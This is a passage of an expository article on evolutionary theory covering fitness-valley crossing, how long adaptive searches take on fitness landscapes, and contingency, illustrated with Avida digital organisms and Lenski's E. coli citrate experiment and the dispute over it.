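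A valley also makes an empty niche weaker evidence that nothing could live there. If 10⁹ bacteria have had a million generations to cross the harmful valley, the expected number of crossings, ΛT, is only 0.002, so the niche would almost certainly still be empty even though an organism could live there.

### Wright's shifting balance

In Wright's *shifting-balance theory*, a species consists of many small, partly isolated groups. Drift carries one group across a fitness valley, selection moves it up a higher peak, and its migrants spread the better combination of genes to the other groups. Bitbol and Schwab modelled a simple version with equal groups of asexual organisms in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (2014). They found that dividing a population speeds up valley crossing significantly only if the groups are small enough for sequential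 fixation, in which the harmful first mutation spreads through a whole group before the beneficial second mutation arises and spreads.

The pond's 10,000 cells could be divided into 100 groups of 100. By Weissman and colleagues' formulas, one of the groups would cross after roughly 400 million generations at best, whereas the undivided population would need 100 trillion. Once the harmful enzyme has spread through a group, the transporter mutation takes another 100 million generations or so to arrive. An ordinary cell that migrates into the group meanwhile has about a 5% chance of taking over, so about 20 migrants would be enough to undo the first step. Yet under the theory, migrants must also spread the better combination to other groups afterwards.

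The best-known critics are Jerry Coyne, Nicholas Barton and Michael Turelli, who argued in 1997 that Wright's theory explains few observations better than ordinary selection in large populations does. A more modest version of Wright's idea has some support. Srivastava and colleagues describe a model in which the first peak a population reached was often highest for populations of intermediate size. Larger populations took bigger steps uphill but explored less of the landscape.

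### Wider valleys and more routes

Each additional harmful intermediate multiplies the founding rate by μ/δ, which in the pond is one in 50 million. If using the new food required three mutations and both intermediates reduced fitness by 5%, a population of 10⁹ bacteria would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ generations to evolve the ability. An additional neutral intermediate makes success only about a hundred times less likely. The amount by which intermediates reduce fitness can therefore matter much more than how many there are.

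The wait also depends on the number of possible routes. If the transporter could also come first at the same cost, the wait would halve. If 50 million different pairs of mutations opened the niche, each with the same costs and rates as the original pair, the population would cross about as fast as if a single mutation were enough. A genome the size of *E. coli*'s allows about 95 trillion pairs of point mutations. Weissman and colleagues therefore think large populations may routinely cross valleys, even when single beneficial mutations are available. But they acknowledge biologists know very little about what fraction of pairs would be beneficial.

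A population may also climb a nearby slope before it crosses the valley, and the slope may lead to a dead end. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, found that medium-sized populations are the most likely to climb such a slope.

### A complex function in digital organisms

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied harder problems with Avida, a software platform in which computer programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. Each population had 3,600 programs, descended from an ancestor that was 50 instructions long and could only copy itself. Programs could gain processing time by performing logical operations on strings of 32 binary digits. The hardest of the nine operations, EQU, marks the positions where two strings match.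 Performing EQU multiplied a program's processing speed by 32, while the easiest operations doubled it. The shortest program the researchers could write to perform EQU had 19 instructions.

| Operations rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tested more genotypes than those rewarded for everything, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million. They failed to evolve EQU because selection did not preserve the simpler operations from which programs could build it. But no particular simpler operation was essential. The researchers tried 36 ways of leaving out one or two rewards, and EQU evolved at least once in each.

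Some populations also crossed valleys. In one that the researchers traced step by step, a mutation destroyed a simpler operation and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had that genotype, but the next mutation in the lineage produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. EQU depended in the same way on a harmful mutation one step earlier in 3 of the 23 successful populations. In a later experiment with digital organisms, *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013), populations that were not allowed harmful mutations ended up less fit than unrestricted ones.

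Avida makes tunnelling easier than it is in bacteria. The ancestral program acquired about 0.2 mutations each time it was copied, roughly 500 times the rate for the whole *E. coli* genome. The researchers also chose an operation that programs could build from simpler rewarded ones. They defend this choice by pointing out that evolutionary theory predicts complex features will arise this way. The experiment supports that claim well, but it can't show how often useful intermediates exist in nature. EQU evolved in 0 of 50 runs without useful intermediates, so its chance of evolving in a run of that length was probably below about 6%, but not necessarily zero.

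### Old functions and spare copies

A feature can evolve without crossing a valley if its early stages are useful for something else. *Exaptation* is when a trait that evolved for one use, or for none, takes on another. In Avida, the first program to perform EQU in the traced population needed 35 of its 60 instructions for that task, and 22 of those also served simpler operations. *Antibiotics as selectors and accelerators of diversity in the mechanisms of resistance* reports that the genes that now protect bacteria against antibiotics are ancient and originally had other roles in the cell, so resistance could evolve from existing genes. A biologist who considers only whether half a resistance mechanism protects against a drug may therefore infer a valley that did not exist.

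Gene duplication can make a valley shallower. If a cell has two copies of a gene, one can keep doing the original job while mutations accumulate in the other. Mutations that would have been harmful in the only copy may then be almost neutral, apart from the fitness lost by maintaining a second copy. That can reduce the wait from 500 million generations to 125,000, as the table above shows. In Avida, genomes tended to grow before EQU appeared, and one of the mutations that completed EQU was a small duplication. But Srivastava and colleagues point out that researchers have given little attention to how such changes in the genome affect movement across fitness landscapes.

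### Changing environments

An intermediate step that lowers fitness in one environment may raise it in another. Suppose the altered enzyme is beneficial on its own for one season, and a million cells have it when conditions return to normal. Before their lineages die out, these cells have a million times as many opportunities to acquire the transporter as a single mutant would. Their chance of producing a successful double mutant is about 1 in 500, compared with 1 in 500 million for a single mutant.

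de Vos, Dawid and colleagues, in *Breaking evolutionary constraint with a trade-off ratchet*, found this effect in the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest lactose. A repressor protein switches these genes off by binding to a matching stretch of DNA. The researchers compared two matching pairs of protein and DNA that differ by six mutations, of which the second represses the genes about 20 times as strongly. If only one partner changes, the two no longer fit together, like a lock and the wrong key.

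The researchers built all 64 combinations of the six mutations, including the two matching pairs, and measured how well each kept the genes off when they were not needed and switched them on when they were. If selection favoured only one of these abilities, none of the 720 possible orders of mutation was accessible, even when mutations could reverse. When the two environments alternated, 21% of the orders were accessible. Many mutations improved one ability at the expense of the other, and no genotype was a local peak in both environments, so a population stuck in one could always improve after a switch. In simulations, populations crossed fastest when the environment changed about as often as mutations arose. The researchers inferred these paths from measurements of gene activity and did not watch a population follow them.

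An experiment with a β-lactamase gene provides more direct evidence. *Environmental changes bridge evolutionary valleys* (2016) compared four selection strategies and found that the best one began by selecting for *low* antibiotic resistance. That strategy led to highly resistant enzymes through a mutation that was harmful at first. The researchers imposed this sequence deliberately, and natural environments don't necessarily change in a helpful order.

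In *The variability of evolvability*, Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) simulated thousands of generations of digital organisms. Variable environments led some populations to higher fitness peaks and hindered others, according to the University of Vermont.

### Recombination

Sexual reproduction can bring together two harmful mutations that arose in different individuals, so neither lineage has to acquire both on its own. It can also separate them again. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, calculated that which effect is stronger depends on r, the probability per generation that *recombination* (the reshuffling of parental genes) separates the two genes. Recombination speeds up crossing most when r is about half of s, in some cases by several orders of magnitude. When r is much larger than s, recombination breaks up the good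 combination faster than selection can spread it.

In one of their examples, a population of 10⁸ had to cross a very shallow valley, where each mutation alone reduced fitness by 0.005% and the two together raised it by 5%. The best rate of recombination made crossing about 20 times faster than in an asexual population, while frequent recombination made it about 200 times slower. In deeper valleys, frequent recombination makes the wait grow exponentially with population size. Genes on different chromosomes recombine at a rate of 0.5, which is ten times the double mutant's advantage in this example. A large sexual population therefore has almost no chance of acquiring a beneficial pair of mutations in such genes if each is substantially harmful alone.

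## Can the search take too long even without a valley?

A population that never has to cross a valley may still run out of time. Genotypes that are all equally fit may surround a better one, so selection gives the population no direction. Or an uphill path may exist but have too many steps to finish in the time available. Either problem is more serious the faster the search time grows with the number of DNA positions that have to be right.

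### Polynomial and exponential growth

Search time grows *exponentially* with the number of positions, L, if each extra position multiplies it by a fixed factor. It grows *polynomially* if it stays below a fixed power of L, such as L² or L³. Going from 1,000 positions to 1,001 quadruples 4^L but adds only 0.2% to L². Computer scientists therefore usually treat polynomial problems as feasible and large exponential ones as infeasible.

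*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) gives formulas for three ways of searching for a single target sequence. The first tries whole sequences at random. In the other two, selection keeps every correct position, but in one of them the positions must be corrected in a fixed order. The table uses four letters and a 1 in 1,000 chance per step that a wrong position becomes correct.

| Positions to get right | Whole sequences at random | One position at a time, in a fixed order | Positions in any order |
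|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million steps | 10,000 steps | 2,900 steps |
| 100 | 10⁶⁰ steps | 100,000 steps | 5,200 steps |
| 1,000 | 10⁶⁰² steps | 1 million steps | 7,500 steps |

The last column illustrates a result from Herbert Wilf and Warren Ewens's 2010 paper "There's plenty of time for evolution". According to the biologist Wilke (2014) in *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, they found that evolution reaches the peak of a perfectly smooth landscape in a time that grows with the logarithm of the number of positions. Every wrong position has a chance of improving at each step, so the number of wrong positions shrinks by a constant fraction per step. Multiplying the number of positions by ten adds only about 2,300 steps.

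This depends on the strong assumption that each position can be improved independently of the others. If epistasis can turn a helpful letter into a harmful one, a position that was right may have to change again, perhaps many times. The disagreement about search times is largely about how far real genes depart from this assumption.

### A target surrounded by flat ground

Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, asked how long a population takes to evolve a function that none of its members has. They argued that selection cannot act on a function performed below some minimum level, so in their basic model all sequences outside the target have the same fitness. The target is an ideal sequence plus every sequence that differs from it at no more than a fraction c of the L positions. Mutations arise one at a time, and each either spreads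 through the population or disappears.

Suppose that a sequence differs from the ideal one at i positions. A random mutation hits one of these with probability i/L, and has a one in three chance of producing the right letter. It hits a matching position with probability (L − i)/L, and always makes it wrong. So

- the chance of a step towards the ideal sequence is i/(3L);
- the chance of a step away from it is (L − i)/L.

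Steps towards and away from the ideal sequence are equally common when i is three quarters of L, which is also how much two random sequences differ on average. When the population is closer than that, steps away outnumber steps towards, and drift carries it back out. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that this produces a sharp threshold. Discovery time is exponential in L if the target tolerates differences at fewer than three quarters of positions, and polynomial otherwise.

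The average bacterial gene has about 1,000 nucleotides. If a target of that length tolerated differences at half of its positions, about one random sequence in 10⁶⁴ would belong to it, and a drifting population would need more than 10⁶⁴ changes on average to find it. Bacteria that divided every 20 minutes for 3.5 billion years would have gone through fewer than 10¹⁴ generations. Even if 10²⁴ populations had searched independently for all that time, each making one change per generation, the chance that any of them had found the target would be below one in 10²⁶. Adding populations only multiplies the chance of success, while the expected search time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so no planet could hold enough populations to compensate.

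Other apparent remedies also fail in the model. Scattering many targets at random may still leave the search infeasible, even if their number grows exponentially with L. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, recombination shortens a search by at most a factor proportional to L. Starting just outside the target does not make the average search feasible either, because most populations that start there drift away and then take exponentially long to return.

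Repeatedly starting near the target does help. In the *regeneration process* that Chatterjee and colleagues propose, gene duplication or some other rearrangement keeps producing sequences only k mutations from the target. In the slides *Time scales of evolutionary trajectories w.r.t sequence length*, Pavlogiannis (2014) puts the chance that one such start reaches the target directly at about 1/L^k or better, where L is the number of positions in the sequence, so L^(k+1) starts make success almost certain. For 1,000 positions and two missing mutations, that is a billion starts. Most of them fail, but the population does not have to wait for the failed sequences to mutate back towards the target.

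Selection can also remove the problem, provided that it acts far enough from the target. In Pavlogiannis's version of the model, each corrected position multiplies fitness by r, and the population has N members. Discovery takes exponential time when

c × (1 + r^(N−1)/3) < 1.

On flat ground r is 1, so the threshold is three quarters. If r is 1.01 and N is 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.014%, so a slope of 1% per correction is enough to bring the population almost to the ideal sequence. This works only if the slope covers the landscape. If the slope begins only where half of the positions already match, the population must first find the bottom of it, which takes exponential time for the same reason as before.

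Wilke objects that the model produces long search times because it assumes wide flat areas, and that whether nature has such areas is an empirical question. Wilke also calls the regeneration process close to a tautology, since it amounts to saying that evolution succeeds where the landscape makes success possible. As evidence that new functions do arise, Wilke cites an estimate that 18 human genes have formed from non-coding DNA since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

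The first objection is right, so the theorem can't be used to argue that evolution has had too little time. The charge of tautology is less fair, because it is not obvious that starting a search near its target fails on its own but succeeds when repeated. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest testing this by breaking a working protein with k mutations and counting how many searches it takes to restore it. Still, the model does not show how often useful sequences lie within a few mutations of existing ones, which Wilke regards as the main unsolved problem.

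The slides also describe a middle case between this model and Wilf and Ewens's. In it, a sequence consists of about L/log L blocks that evolve independently, and selection preserves each block once it works. Each block has about log L positions. Finding one takes time exponential in log L, which is a power of L, so the whole search takes polynomial time. Evolution can therefore find blocks by blind search without taking exponential time overall, as long as the blocks are short.

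### A climb that doubles with every gene

Even on a landscape with slopes everywhere, a population may take exponentially long to reach a peak. In the 1970s, Victor Klee and George Minty showed how to build a path that long by repeated doubling. The table gives a version for three genes, each with or without a mutation, using invented fitness values.

| Mutations present | None | A | A, B | B | B, C | A, B, C | A, C | C |
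|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.07 |

Each genotype differs from the next by one mutation, and each step raises fitness. The first four columns form a path for genes A and B alone. Gene C then gains its mutation, which reverses the direction of selection on A and B, so the population retraces that path. A fourth gene could reverse the path through all eight columns in the same way. With n genes the path has 2ⁿ − 1 steps, so 20 genes give a path of about a million steps and 60 genes give a path of more than 10¹⁸ steps.

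This landscape has a single peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis, so the population cannot get stuck. It also has shortcuts, such as mutation C, which takes the first genotype straight to the peak. If the fittest available mutant always spreads, the population arrives in one step. If each fitter mutant is equally likely to spread, it takes about three steps on average instead of seven. To show that evolution would be slow, theorists need landscapes that have no shortcuts or where populations miss them.

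*Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) describes both kinds of landscape. The first has a single peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis, and from every genotype some uphill path reaches the peak in at most n steps, where n is the number of genes. Yet a population that takes random uphill steps almost always misses these short paths. The number of steps it needs grows at least as fast as e^(c × n^(1/3)) for some positive constant c, which is faster than any polynomial. The second kind is a family of NK landscapes with K = 2, meaning that each gene's contribution to fitness depends on two others. From some starting genotypes, *every* uphill path to a peak is exponentially long.

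In 2019, Kaznatcheev described a landscape of 120 genes with a single peak, an example that Srivastava and colleagues quote in their review. Even if a new set of mutants arose and the fittest took over every second, the population would need more seconds to reach the peak than have passed since the Big Bang. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, and doubling the number one 59 times gives a larger number than that. A path that doubled in length with every two extra genes would therefore have more steps than that before the 120th gene.

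### Why even a local peak can be hard to find

Kaznatcheev's 2013 preprint also proves that finding a local peak in NK landscapes with K = 2 is *PLS-complete*. PLS (polynomial local search) is a class of problems in which a computer can quickly produce a first candidate, calculate a candidate's score, and either find a better neighbour or confirm that none exists. A PLS-complete problem is among the hardest in the class, because a method that always solved it in polynomial time could be converted into one for every other problem in PLS.

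Most computer scientists doubt that any such method exists. If they are right, no evolutionary process that a computer can simulate efficiently will reach a local peak in polynomial time on every landscape of this kind. This applies to processes with sex, drift, high mutation rates or mechanisms that biologists have yet to discover, as long as a computer can simulate them efficiently. But the result concerns the hardest landscapes in the family, and a typical one may not be hard. When K is 0 or 1, an algorithm can find even the global peak quickly.

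Kaznatcheev concludes that biologists should stop assuming that organisms sit on local peaks and should describe them as "adapting to" their environment, not "adapted for" it. This matters more for claims that an organism is optimal than for claims that a niche will fill. A population that never reaches a peak can keep improving, and it can live in a new niche long before it becomes as good at it as possible. A long climb leaves a niche empty only if organisms can't live there early in the climb.

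### Which patterns of interaction guarantee a short climb?

More recent work tries to identify what makes a landscape easy or hard. It represents genes as points in a network, with a line between any two that interact. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019), in *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints*, proved that if each of n genes has two variants and the network is a *tree*, meaning it contains no closed loops, no uphill path can have more than n(n + 1)/2 steps. This limit holds regardless of which beneficial mutation spreads at each step. For 120 genes, it is 7,260 steps.

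Small changes remove the guarantee. With three variants per gene, even a chain in which each gene interacts only with its neighbours can have an exponentially long uphill path. This exception matters because DNA has four letters. With two variants, loops in the network of interactions are enough. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues, 2026) describes a landscape of 121 genes in which 60 triangles of interacting genes share one central gene. One uphill path has about 10.7 billion steps, but from any genotype some uphill path reaches a peak in at most 362 steps.

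The table shows the worst case for n genes with two variants each. In the last two rows, the genes form a series of overlapping groups. Every interaction falls within a group, and the groups containing any given gene are consecutive.

| Pattern of interactions | Longest uphill path | Shortest uphill path from the worst start |
|---|---|---|
| None | n | n |
| Tree | n(n + 1)/2 | n |
| Triangles that share one gene | exponential | at most 3n − 1 |
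| Overlapping groups of three | exponential | unknown |
| Overlapping groups of four | exponential | exponential |

The last row comes from Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*. They linked blocks of eight genes so that every upward path from one starting genotype is long. They conjecture that this is impossible with groups of three. When the groups are this small, an algorithm given the whole network of interactions can find the best genotype quickly, but a population cannot, because selection acts only on the mutants that arise.

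A long search is less of a risk when a few hub genes dominate the network. *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter* (Kaznatcheev, 2026) shows that if every interaction involves at least one of k hubs, a population taking random uphill steps reaches a peak in at most 2^k × n(n − k) steps on average, where n is the number of genes. For 120 genes, this limit is about 112,000 steps with three hubs and about 13 billion with 20. Some of this growth is unavoidable, because the paper also constructs landscapes with 120 genes and 20 hubs in which every uphill path from one genotype has at least 7 million steps. In these landscapes, the hubs pass through a series of combinations in which only consecutive combinations are one mutation apart, so there are no shortcuts.

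How quickly a population reaches a peak can depend as much on how it climbs as on the landscape. In *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024), Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez study *conditionally smooth* landscapes, where the genes can be ordered so that the better variant of each gene depends only on genes earlier in the order. Random uphill steps find the peak of such a landscape quickly. Always taking the largest available step, as the strongest selection would, can take exponentially long, because a large gain now may lead to a long series of reversals later.

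### Do natural populations face climbs like these?

Nobody knows whether landscapes with exponentially long climbs exist in nature or are common. Srivastava and colleagues say so in their review and warn against drawing conclusions about natural evolution from these models, which they regard as gross oversimplifications. Kaznatcheev defends studying the worst case by arguing that studying the average case is not well founded either. Biologists who study average NK landscapes have to choose a distribution from which to draw random fitness values, and there is little evidence for any particular choice.

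The measured landscapes offer some evidence that the search is quick on a small scale. In the DHFR simulations, for example, the climbs to high peaks were short. But that landscape covered only nine nucleotides, and the theoretical results concern what happens as the number of interacting positions grows. An experiment on a few genes therefore cannot rule out a long climb involving a hundred genes.

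Kaznatcheev also points to laboratory populations of *E. coli* that were still becoming fitter after more than 50,000 generations in a constant environment. This is consistent with very distant peaks, but also, as Kaznatcheev acknowledges in the preprint, with a shorter climb that slows near the top or a series of small valleys. Richard Lenski, who started the experiment, estimated that as few as 100 beneficial point mutations had spread in the first 20,000 generations, which is far below an exponential number.

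Selection's limited precision is a stronger reason to doubt that populations make exponentially long climbs. In a population of 10⁸, selection has little effect on advantages smaller than about 10⁻⁸. If every step has to raise fitness by at least that much, a climb that doubles fitness can have at most about 70 million steps. A climb of 10¹⁸ steps would need either an absurdly large total increase in fitness or advantages too small for selection to act on. The triangle landscape has the same problem. Its gene effects grow 11-fold from one block to the next, so with 30 blocks the largest are about 10³⁰ times the smallest.

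This argument does not guarantee that the population will find the peak. Where advantages are too small for selection to act on, the landscape is effectively flat, and the population faces Chatterjee and colleagues' problem instead of Kaznatcheev's. The argument also allows climbs of millions of steps, which a computer scientist would consider short but which could be far too slow for large animals.

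Real populations also hold many mutants at once, recombine them and sometimes cross valleys, so a theorem about climbing uphill one mutation at a time may not apply to them. The PLS result covers these processes too, but its claim is weaker, that no single process succeeds efficiently on every landscape. Life can fill a great many niches without natural selection succeeding on every landscape.

### How fast selection can accumulate information

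Wilf and Ewens's fast search is limited by its formula, which doesn't restrict how many positions selection can work on at once. As a result, the rate at which selection gathers information keeps rising with the number of positions. Choosing one letter out of four takes two bits of information. In the any-order search in the first table, all 1,000 positions are correct after about 7,500 steps, which is 0.27 bits per step. By the same formula, a million positions would take about 14,400 steps, or 139 bits per step.

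Selection can act only if some organisms leave fewer descendants than others. Suppose that every cell divides once per generation and half of the offspring die. A favoured type can then at most double its share of the population each generation, so a single mutant among 10⁹ cells needs at least 30 generations to take over, however useful its mutation is. If each of 1,000 beneficial mutations arose only after the previous one had spread, they would take at least 30,000 generations.

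Michal Hledík, Nick Barton and Gašper Tkačik derived a general limit on how fast selection can add information to a population in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022). They measure information by how far selection moves a population away from the states that mutation and drift alone would produce. The gain per generation cannot exceed the population size multiplied by the cost of selection, measured as either the variation in relative fitness or how far average fitness falls short of the best. The limit holds for any form of selection, mutation and recombination. They also find that keeping one gene firmly fixed on one of two variants has a high cost of selection, whereas maintaining the same bit of information has a low one if it is spread across many genes that selection biases only slightly.

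Under this rule, larger populations have higher ceilings. Once a population reaches its ceiling, the time it needs grows at least in proportion to the information required, even if every gene can improve independently. The search is therefore slower than in Wilf and Ewens's model, where the time grows logarithmically, but the time is still polynomial.

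## How much does the outcome depend on history?

Two populations with the same size, mutation rate and food can end up living in different ways. Mutations arrive in a random order, and because of epistasis, an early mutation can change which later ones are beneficial. If such accidents matter a great deal, one population may fill a niche that an initially identical population leaves empty.

### Gould's tape and Conway Morris's destinations

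Stephen Jay Gould's book *Wonderful Life* (1989) is about the Burgess Shale, a bed of Canadian fossils about 500 million years old. Many of the animals there have body designs that later disappeared. Gould suspected that survival had depended on accidents such as unpredictable catastrophes, whereas the traditional explanation was that the losers were inferior. He imagined rewinding the "tape" of life to that time and letting it run again. *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* quotes his reasoning that if every replay resembled the original, then "what really happened pretty much had to occur". But Gould expected the replays to turn out differently. Even after a million of them, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again".

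The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris used much of the same evidence to argue that evolution repeats itself. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he wrote that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". According to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, he compared evolution to a drop of water pulled by gravity along a predictable path to the ocean. Life on Earth offers a finite set of niches, and each poses problems with a finite number of engineering solutions. His main evidence is *convergence*, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages.

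The forward argument requires less than Conway Morris claims, because it predicts only that something will occupy an open niche, whatever the occupant looks like. Most niches might therefore still fill even if Gould is right that humans would not evolve again.

### Two meanings of contingency

*Contingency* is the dependence of an evolutionary outcome on particular earlier events that could have gone otherwise. Gould never defined the term formally, and the philosopher John Beatty pointed out in 2006 that Gould had described two different experiments. In one, the tape of life restarts from identical conditions. In the other, someone first makes a tiny change. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, link the first experiment to *unpredictability*, which means that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and the second to *causal dependence*,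 which means that the outcome depends on what happened earlier.

Suppose either of two enzymes would let the pond's bacteria digest the new compound equally well. Identical ponds may then end up with different enzymes, depending on which mutation arises first. This unpredictability doesn't weaken the forward argument, because the niche fills either way. Now suppose an enzyme helps only cells that already have the transporter. The outcome then depends causally on an earlier mutation, but it is still easy to predict if nearly every population acquires the transporter. Causal dependence leaves niches empty only when the necessary earlier events are unlikely or slow to happen.

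Beatty also writes that random mutations make the future somewhat independent of the past, whereas historical constraints on variation "inscribe the future with the past" (article copy hosted by BMSIS, 2012).

### Twelve populations and an unused food

The best-known test of these ideas is Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment. In 1988 Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations they freeze samples that they can later revive.

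The medium also contains citrate, about 12 molecules for every molecule of glucose. Blount's doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (2011), explains that citrate keeps iron dissolved so that the bacteria can absorb it. The large quantity is a historical accident, because the recipe dates from 1950 and later laboratories never reduced the amount.

*E. coli* can process citrate once it is inside the cell. It has a gene, *citT*, for a transporter that brings citrate in, but it does not normally use this gene when oxygen is present. Microbiologists have long used its inability to grow on citrate in oxygen to help identify the species. The citrate in Lenski's flasks was therefore what Blount called "an open ecological opportunity" from the first day.

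In January 2003, a researcher noticed that one of the twelve flasks was much cloudier than the others. Contamination had caused every earlier case, so the team discarded the population and restarted it from a sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the flask was cloudy again, and tests showed that the bacteria were growing on citrate and belonged to the original population. The team found from frozen samples that weak citrate users had appeared by generation 31,500. The population grew several-fold once stronger ones had evolved. Blount, Lenski and Losos report that none of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability after more than 65,000 generations.

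### Replaying the tape

The long delay had two likely explanations. The ability might require a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred at any time in any flask, or it might require an earlier mutation that only this population had acquired. If the second was right, bacteria from later in the population's history should evolve the ability more easily.

Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski published a test in 2008 in which they revived bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 *clones* (lines that each descend from one cell) taken from the first 15,000 generations. Later clones were significantly more likely to produce them. In total the team replayed evolution from 270 clones. Citrate users evolved 17 times, from 13 clones that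 all came from generation 20,000 or later.

In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) estimated that the ancestor mutated to use citrate at a rate of at most 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation. Each flask initially produced about 500 million new cells a day, so even at the maximum rate, a citrate user would have appeared once every 15 years on average. Most such mutants would soon have died out by chance. The founding rate Λ was therefore very low at the start, although each population tested billions of mutations.

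### How the bacteria came to use citrate

The ability first arose when a stretch of 2,933 base pairs containing *citT* was duplicated, leaving two copies end to end. This placed one copy of *citT* behind the promoter of another gene, *rnk*, which is active in oxygen, so the cells could then make the transporter in oxygen too. Blount, Barrick and colleagues call this step *actualisation*.

The new ability was almost useless at first. When the researchers built the new arrangement into a clone that could not use citrate, its cells took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to begin growing on citrate, but in the experiment the next transfer always came within 24 hours. Still, the engineered cells had an advantage of about 1% over their unmodified relatives.

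In the next stage, *refinement*, the bacteria gained extra copies of the new arrangement, as many as nine in one clone. A clone that could not use citrate grew strongly on it when given many copies. Another change was a mutation near the gene *dctA*. The CitT transporter exports succinate, a useful compound, in exchange for citrate, and the mutation helps cells take the succinate back.

The stage before the duplication, *potentiation*, is harder to identify. By generation 20,000 the population had split into three coexisting lineages. In the replays, citrate users evolved from 8 of the 37 clones in the lineage that later evolved citrate use, but from 4 of the 152 clones in the other two. Blount, Barrick and colleagues infer that at least two earlier mutations mattered, one before the lineages separated and one in the lineage that later used citrate. They also gave many copies of the new arrangement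 to the ancestor and to a clone from each lineage. All could then grow on citrate, but the ancestor and the clones from the other two lineages grew poorly. The duplication's effect therefore depended on mutations already present, a dependence called epistasis.

One of these earlier mutations was in *gltA*, the gene for an enzyme that makes citrate inside the cell (Quandt and colleagues, *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*). It seems to have spread because it helped bacteria live on acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose. Once the bacteria were using citrate efficiently, the same mutation became harmful, and later mutations compensated for it. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* also reports that adaptation to acetate made access to citrate slightly beneficial, where it had previously been harmful.

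Competition within the population also delayed citrate use. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the ability would have been slightly beneficial to the ancestor. But in the early years, cells with mutations that greatly improved growth on glucose kept spreading, and they outcompeted any rare cell that gained a small benefit from citrate. These mutations then made citrate use harmful to the cells that carried them. By the time the acetate mutations had reversed this, large improvements on glucose had become rare, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

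### The dispute over how rare the ability is

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some after only about 12 generations. In some flasks, citrate was the only food. In others, a little glucose or glycerol supported about six generations of growth, leaving the bacteria with mainly citrate for the rest of the week until the next transfer. As in Lenski's flask, the mutations produced extra copies of *citT* and gave it new promoters. Bacteria without *citT* never gained the ability to use citrate.

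The table shows the results with as much citrate as in Lenski's medium. REL606, the strain Lenski used, belongs to the B group of strains. K-12 is another common laboratory strain.

| Strain | Flasks with citrate users after nine weeks | Mutants from medium with glucose | Mutants from medium with glycerol |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-12 | 15 of 16 | 11 | 4 |
| B | 4 of 12 | 0 | 4 |
| REL606 | 6 of 12 | 1 | 5 |

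Van Hofwegen and colleagues conclude that conditions in Lenski's experiment made the ability to use citrate rare. Daily transfers removed weak citrate users before they could benefit from the citrate, and glucose prevented cells from making the transporter that recovers succinate. REL606 also has an old deletion that keeps it from making this transporter. A later letter from the same group, *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, emphasises that K-12 does not need the extra mutation that overcomes this defect.

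Lenski's group accepts that other *E. coli* can evolve the ability to use citrate. In his thesis, Blount had already discussed a citrate-using mutant that another researcher reported in 1982. In their review, Blount, Lenski and Losos respond that isolating the new mutants required "prolonged, intense, and focused selection". Roth and Maisnier-Patin, in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, side more with the critics. They suggest that the delay may have resulted from intermittent selection, since citrate use could help the bacteria in Lenski's flasks for only part of each day. In the news report *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, Taylor describes the debate as more about semantics than science.

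The critics have shown that *E. coli* does not need 30,000 generations of preparation to use citrate, but their conclusion that Lenski's experiment refutes Gould's idea of contingency does not follow. The replays compared early and late clones under the same conditions, so the conditions cannot explain why only the late ones produced citrate users. The critics' own results also depend on history. K-12 evolved the ability in almost every flask and REL606 in half of them, and the critics attribute part of the difference to a deletion that REL606 carried before the experiment began. Only one of their REL606 mutants came from the medium with glucose, which most resembled Lenski's.

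Van Hofwegen and colleagues also object that no gene with a new function evolved. This objection is relevant to whether a new species has formed and to how genes with new functions originate, but it matters much less for the forward argument, since a bacterium can enter a new niche by using an old gene in a new way.

### An open niche in twelve flasks

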